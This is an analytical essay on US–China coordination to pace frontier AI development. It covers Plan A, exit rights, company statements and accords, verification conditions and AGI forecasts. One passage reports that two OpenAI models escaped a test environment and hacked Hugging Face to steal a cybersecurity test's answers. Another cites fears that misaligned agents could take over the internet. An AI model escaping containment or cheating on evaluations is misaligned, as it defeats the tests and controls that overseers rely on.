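The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction and asks critics to compare it with other actual plans. It also argues that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. But the other country has to sign too, and Friedman's objection is about the terms on which both would sign. The kind of disaster Harris expects could change both governments' minds, because it might make each of them fear AI more than it fears the other.

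Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, notice periods before withdrawal, and national laws that survive a change of leader. Governments are more likely to accept such a deal, but they could also leave it more easily, including in the last months before AGI, when leaving would be most tempting.

### Bad rules and the value of a way out

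An agreement that nobody can leave also preserves its mistakes. A limit on training that is safe in 2027 might be far too high by 2032, and a badly written rule could block medical research for years if one approver refuses to sign a correction.

The method in *AGI and Lock-In* might also preserve a tyranny, since it would work for a dictator's aims as well as for a treaty's, and those aims could outlive the dictator. Less extreme abuses could come much sooner. The critic of Plan A fears that its monitoring equipment would let governments read almost everything people ask AI, because the plan guarantees privacy for only a small share of computing power. The AI Futures Project responds that surveillance would be worse without the plan, and that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private. Another participant in the exchange was unconvinced, arguing that two governments able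 to enforce the plan could agree on a version without the privacy protections.

As protections, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring the consent of several states for every change to the rules and applying the rules only to specialised AI chips, never to phones or home computers. Small clusters might also keep a permanent right to run anything, although algorithmic progress would gradually turn that right into a loophole.

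The right to leave an agreement also protects its members. Governments join more readily when they know they can get out, and members have to keep the terms tolerable for one another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. For AI, how long it takes to leave matters more than whether leaving is possible. If a state needed two years to make chips outside the rules, its rivals would have two years to respond, and no state would be stuck with a bad rule forever. The delay has to come from a physical limit, such as the time it takes to make chips, because a government ready to break the rest of the agreement could also break a promise to wait 12 months.

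## How close is such a point, and what do forecasters expect?

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement on AI development. How close they are to a coordination threshold depends on whether companies want to slow down, whether governments would make them do so, and whether each country could verify the other's compliance before AGI arrives. Companies have moved furthest toward coordination, at least in what they say.

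### What the companies have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees argued that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

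A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement nevertheless does not ask any company to slow down now.

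The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count in which they make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and hardly anyone at xAI seems to have signed.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. Some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%, and Soares argued that a bridge with such estimates would be closed immediately. Some signatories worried instead about slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed anyway because he considers a planned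 response better than a panicked one. The signatories therefore broadly agree that a way to slow down should exist, but agree much less about using it.

Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The important condition is that others pause too. OpenAI endorsed the July statement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

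In September, Amodei went further, arguing in an essay that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward".

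Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement with China. The second step needs government support because some cooperation between competitors may be illegal.

None of this requires AI development to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An industry that followed these rules would still be building AGI, but not as fast as possible, so it would no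 longer be racing.

Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. A leader who objects only to pausing alone could accept a treaty, but one who thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay might not.

### Have they slowed down?

Some evidence suggests that companies will make sacrifices. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators in. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the evaluators have less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This gap is serious because Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that pacing can fail if companies can hide their progress from each other.

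OpenAI has promised in its safety policy to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the breach may have reached that level, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A company that decides for itself whether it has reached such a level can easily find reasons to continue.

Releases have not visibly slowed either. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer and GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies might have released models faster without their new caution, but outsiders can't tell.

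Their spending also points towards more development. In October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

This spending makes it much harder to shut data centres down than to slow training. If $740 billion of equipment lasted five years, leaving it idle would waste about $400 million a day. But a company that trained fewer models could use the chips to serve customers instead. Investors might lose less from pacing than from a shutdown, as long as customers kept paying for models that improved more slowly.

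### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has four layers:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems.
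2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. It is also not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Reuters reported in December that the six signatories must have safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

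A company could follow all of this and still train the largest model it can afford as quickly as it can. The auditors may be useful later, because they will learn how to inspect a frontier developer from the inside. For now, they report to the company's own board, so their audits do not reassure the Chinese government.

The American government has shown that it can restrict who can use a finished model. According to Nolan, it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither action limited the training of new models.

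At a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents. One likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country.

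Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two sides share ways of testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi Jinping then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

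The understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their governments put that earlier one in writing. A separate declaration by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders in Shenzhen covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI (Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026)).

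None of these arrangements limits AI development. American chip controls slow it, but only in China. The United States tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Neither government has shown much interest in going further. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, as Alberto reports, and told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Xi did call for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control, so he might accept some limits, but probably not ones that preserve an American lead.

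### How many of the conditions hold?

A lasting barrier based on compute would need all seven of the conditions set out at the beginning. They stand as follows:

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute stays necessary | Holds for now, since training a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips |
| Authorities can trace the chips | Partly. Epoch AI traced 78% to an owner, but no government has counted a rival's chips |
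| Inspectors can check what chips are doing | Only by crude methods, such as confirming that chips are switched off |
| Methods improve slowly enough | No, and neither country restricts the research |
| No dangerous model is loose | Probably holds, but open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months |
| Every capable state takes part | No. The two main states discuss incidents and have no limits to join |
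| Violations meet a credible response | No. Governments have not agreed on what a violation would be |

Agreements have done little to create the two conditions that hold, or probably hold. Training is expensive because of how current AI works, and nobody has yet released a catastrophically dangerous model. Both could change without any government decision.

A self-enforcing agreement would not need the whole list, because neither side would want to race. But each government would have to believe that racing while the other held back would be worse for it than mutual restraint, and Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he doesn't believe this.

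### What do forecasters expect from diplomacy?

The specialists VOA interviewed before the Shenzhen meeting expected little. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a major breakthrough in November. They were right about November, but a correct prediction about one meeting is little evidence of what will happen over the next five years.

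Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of Plan A, has published probabilities for five broad ways in which governments and companies might handle AI. After the July statement, he raised his probabilities for the more careful ones. He calls the numbers guesses, and his co-authors give different ones. Mowshowitz also became more hopeful because so many people had signed the statement. Both reacted before Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

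An agreement would also have to last. The AI Futures Project estimates a 48% chance that Plan A's agreement would fail within ten years. If the chance of reaching the agreement were 20%, the chance of reaching one that lasted ten years would be about 10%.

Sceptics have the better record on earlier calls for a pause. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed, but the leading developers carried on and no government imposed a moratorium. Amodei now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so the letter's failure may be a poor guide to what happens next.

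Predictions about treaties also depend heavily on how the question is worded. A 2023 prediction that countries would sign a legally binding AI treaty within two years would have been correct, because the Council of Europe opened one for signature in September 2024 and the United States signed it that day. But that treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful AI may become. A useful forecast would need to be about something narrower, such as whether the United States and China will both accept a cap on training runs and admit inspectors to verify it.

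### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts of AGI are more common and more precise, but they also measure different things:

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | December 2024 | Somebody announces a general AI that passes several tests, including a long conversation and a robotic assembly task | 2031 |
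| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | End of 2028 |

The first row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date in the first row. The two events are almost the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, and with a gap that large, many of the researchers evidently had no settled view.

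Forecasts have also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median forecast for when AI could do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2020, Metaculus users thought AGI was about fifty years away.

Some respected forecasters have greatly underestimated AI's abilities. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

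Kokotajlo's forecast is the most recent and the most relevant to an agreement, since automated research is what the July signatories feared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote at the time that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid self-improvement, plausible within two years. But Kokotajlo's estimates have also changed, and in late 2025 he was putting AGI at around 2030. People who expect very fast progress are also more likely to make a career of forecasting it, and those who sign open letters about it may be more worried than their colleagues.

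### Which comes first, verification or automated research?

The estimates given earlier for verification range from one or two years for equipment at existing data centres to up to eight years for mechanisms built into new chips.

A median forecast of two years does not mean that governments have two years, because there is a 50% chance that they have less. Suppose that AI research is equally likely to become fully automated in each year that it has not already done so. The table shows the chance that this happens before verification is ready, if work on verification starts now:

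| Time needed for verification | Median 2 years away | Median 5 years away | Median 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 years | 50% | 24% | 7% |
| 5 years | 82% | 50% | 16% |
| 8 years | 94% | 67% | 24% |

The columns roughly match Kokotajlo's forecast, the Metaculus forecast and the researchers' survey. The last two concern AGI, which would probably come after automated research, so they overstate the time available. The assumption of an equal chance each year is also crude. Someone who thinks the necessary breakthroughs are some way off would put less of the risk in the first year or two.

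Delay matters most in the first column. If governments wait a year before starting a two-year programme, the chance that verification comes too late rises from 50% to 65%. Governments could also slow AI development. If pacing moved the median from two years to four, the chance that a two-year programme would finish too late would fall from 50% to 29%. This is the strongest practical case for Amodei's extra year or two, though he wants to spend that time mainly on alignment.

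If timelines are short, governments cannot wait for secure chips. They would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and switching chips off, and accept more intrusion and lost income than under a mature system. They would probably also have to agree in 2027, while Trump is president. Reaching the threshold would then depend almost entirely on whether two leaders who do not currently want limits change their minds.

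Longer timelines make an agreement much easier to verify but may make it harder to keep the means of racing out of reach. Twenty years would be enough time to build and test almost every proposed verification method, and to negotiate through several changes of government. But it would also give China time to build its own supply of advanced chips, and researchers time to reduce how many chips a dangerous model needs. If AGI really is twenty years away, though, that may be because methods improve more slowly than current estimates suggest, or because AGI needs far more compute than people now think. Either would help a barrier based on compute to last.

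### Would a crisis bring an agreement?

Many people who expect an agreement think a disaster will have to come first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who studies China's military use of AI, told VOA that deadly mistakes would happen repeatedly until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider.

History gives some support to this. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and both leaders saw how easily they could lose control of events. By the following August, the two countries had set up a hotline and, after years of slow negotiation, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

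The same case also supports the opposite view, because the crisis made the competition safer but did not end it. The two countries moved their tests underground, carried out more of them after the treaty than before it, and kept building warheads.

The Hugging Face breach was a much smaller shock, but it shows how today's governments and companies react when AI frightens them. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to slow down, the heads of four rival companies had backed the idea, and the White House had signed an accord. Washington and Beijing had also agreed to open an incident channel. Most sceptics would have predicted a slower response. But the governments chose audits and a telephone line, which they could adopt without weakening their positions in the race.

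A larger disaster might push the two governments further, especially if it harmed both countries and plainly came from an AI that nobody controlled. If it came from a weapon or a cyberattack, each government might blame the other and decide that it needed better AI to defend itself. A disaster that convinced both leaders might also come too late, because the AI that caused it could already be too capable to contain.

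These possibilities make any single probability sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose two forecasters agree on a 40% chance of a major AI disaster by 2030, and on a 5% chance of a US–China limit on training if no disaster happens. One thinks a disaster would raise the chance of a limit to 10%, and the other thinks 50%. Their overall forecasts are then 7% and 23%. Almost all of the difference comes from how they expect the two countries' leaders to react to an event with no close precedent, and nobody can estimate that reaction from past data.

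Forecasts can also change what happens. Kennedy warned about the spread of nuclear weapons partly to win support for a test ban that would help prevent it. Forecasts that AGI is near may likewise lead governments to negotiate or to develop it faster.

In the stag hunt table used earlier, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If American officials trust a forecast that China is 40% likely to hold back, their best response is to race, which gives China good reason to race too. With a forecast of 60%, both could hold back. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement for a related reason, to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That can work among companies whose leaders already want to slow down, but it works much less well on a government that would still prefer to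 win the race.
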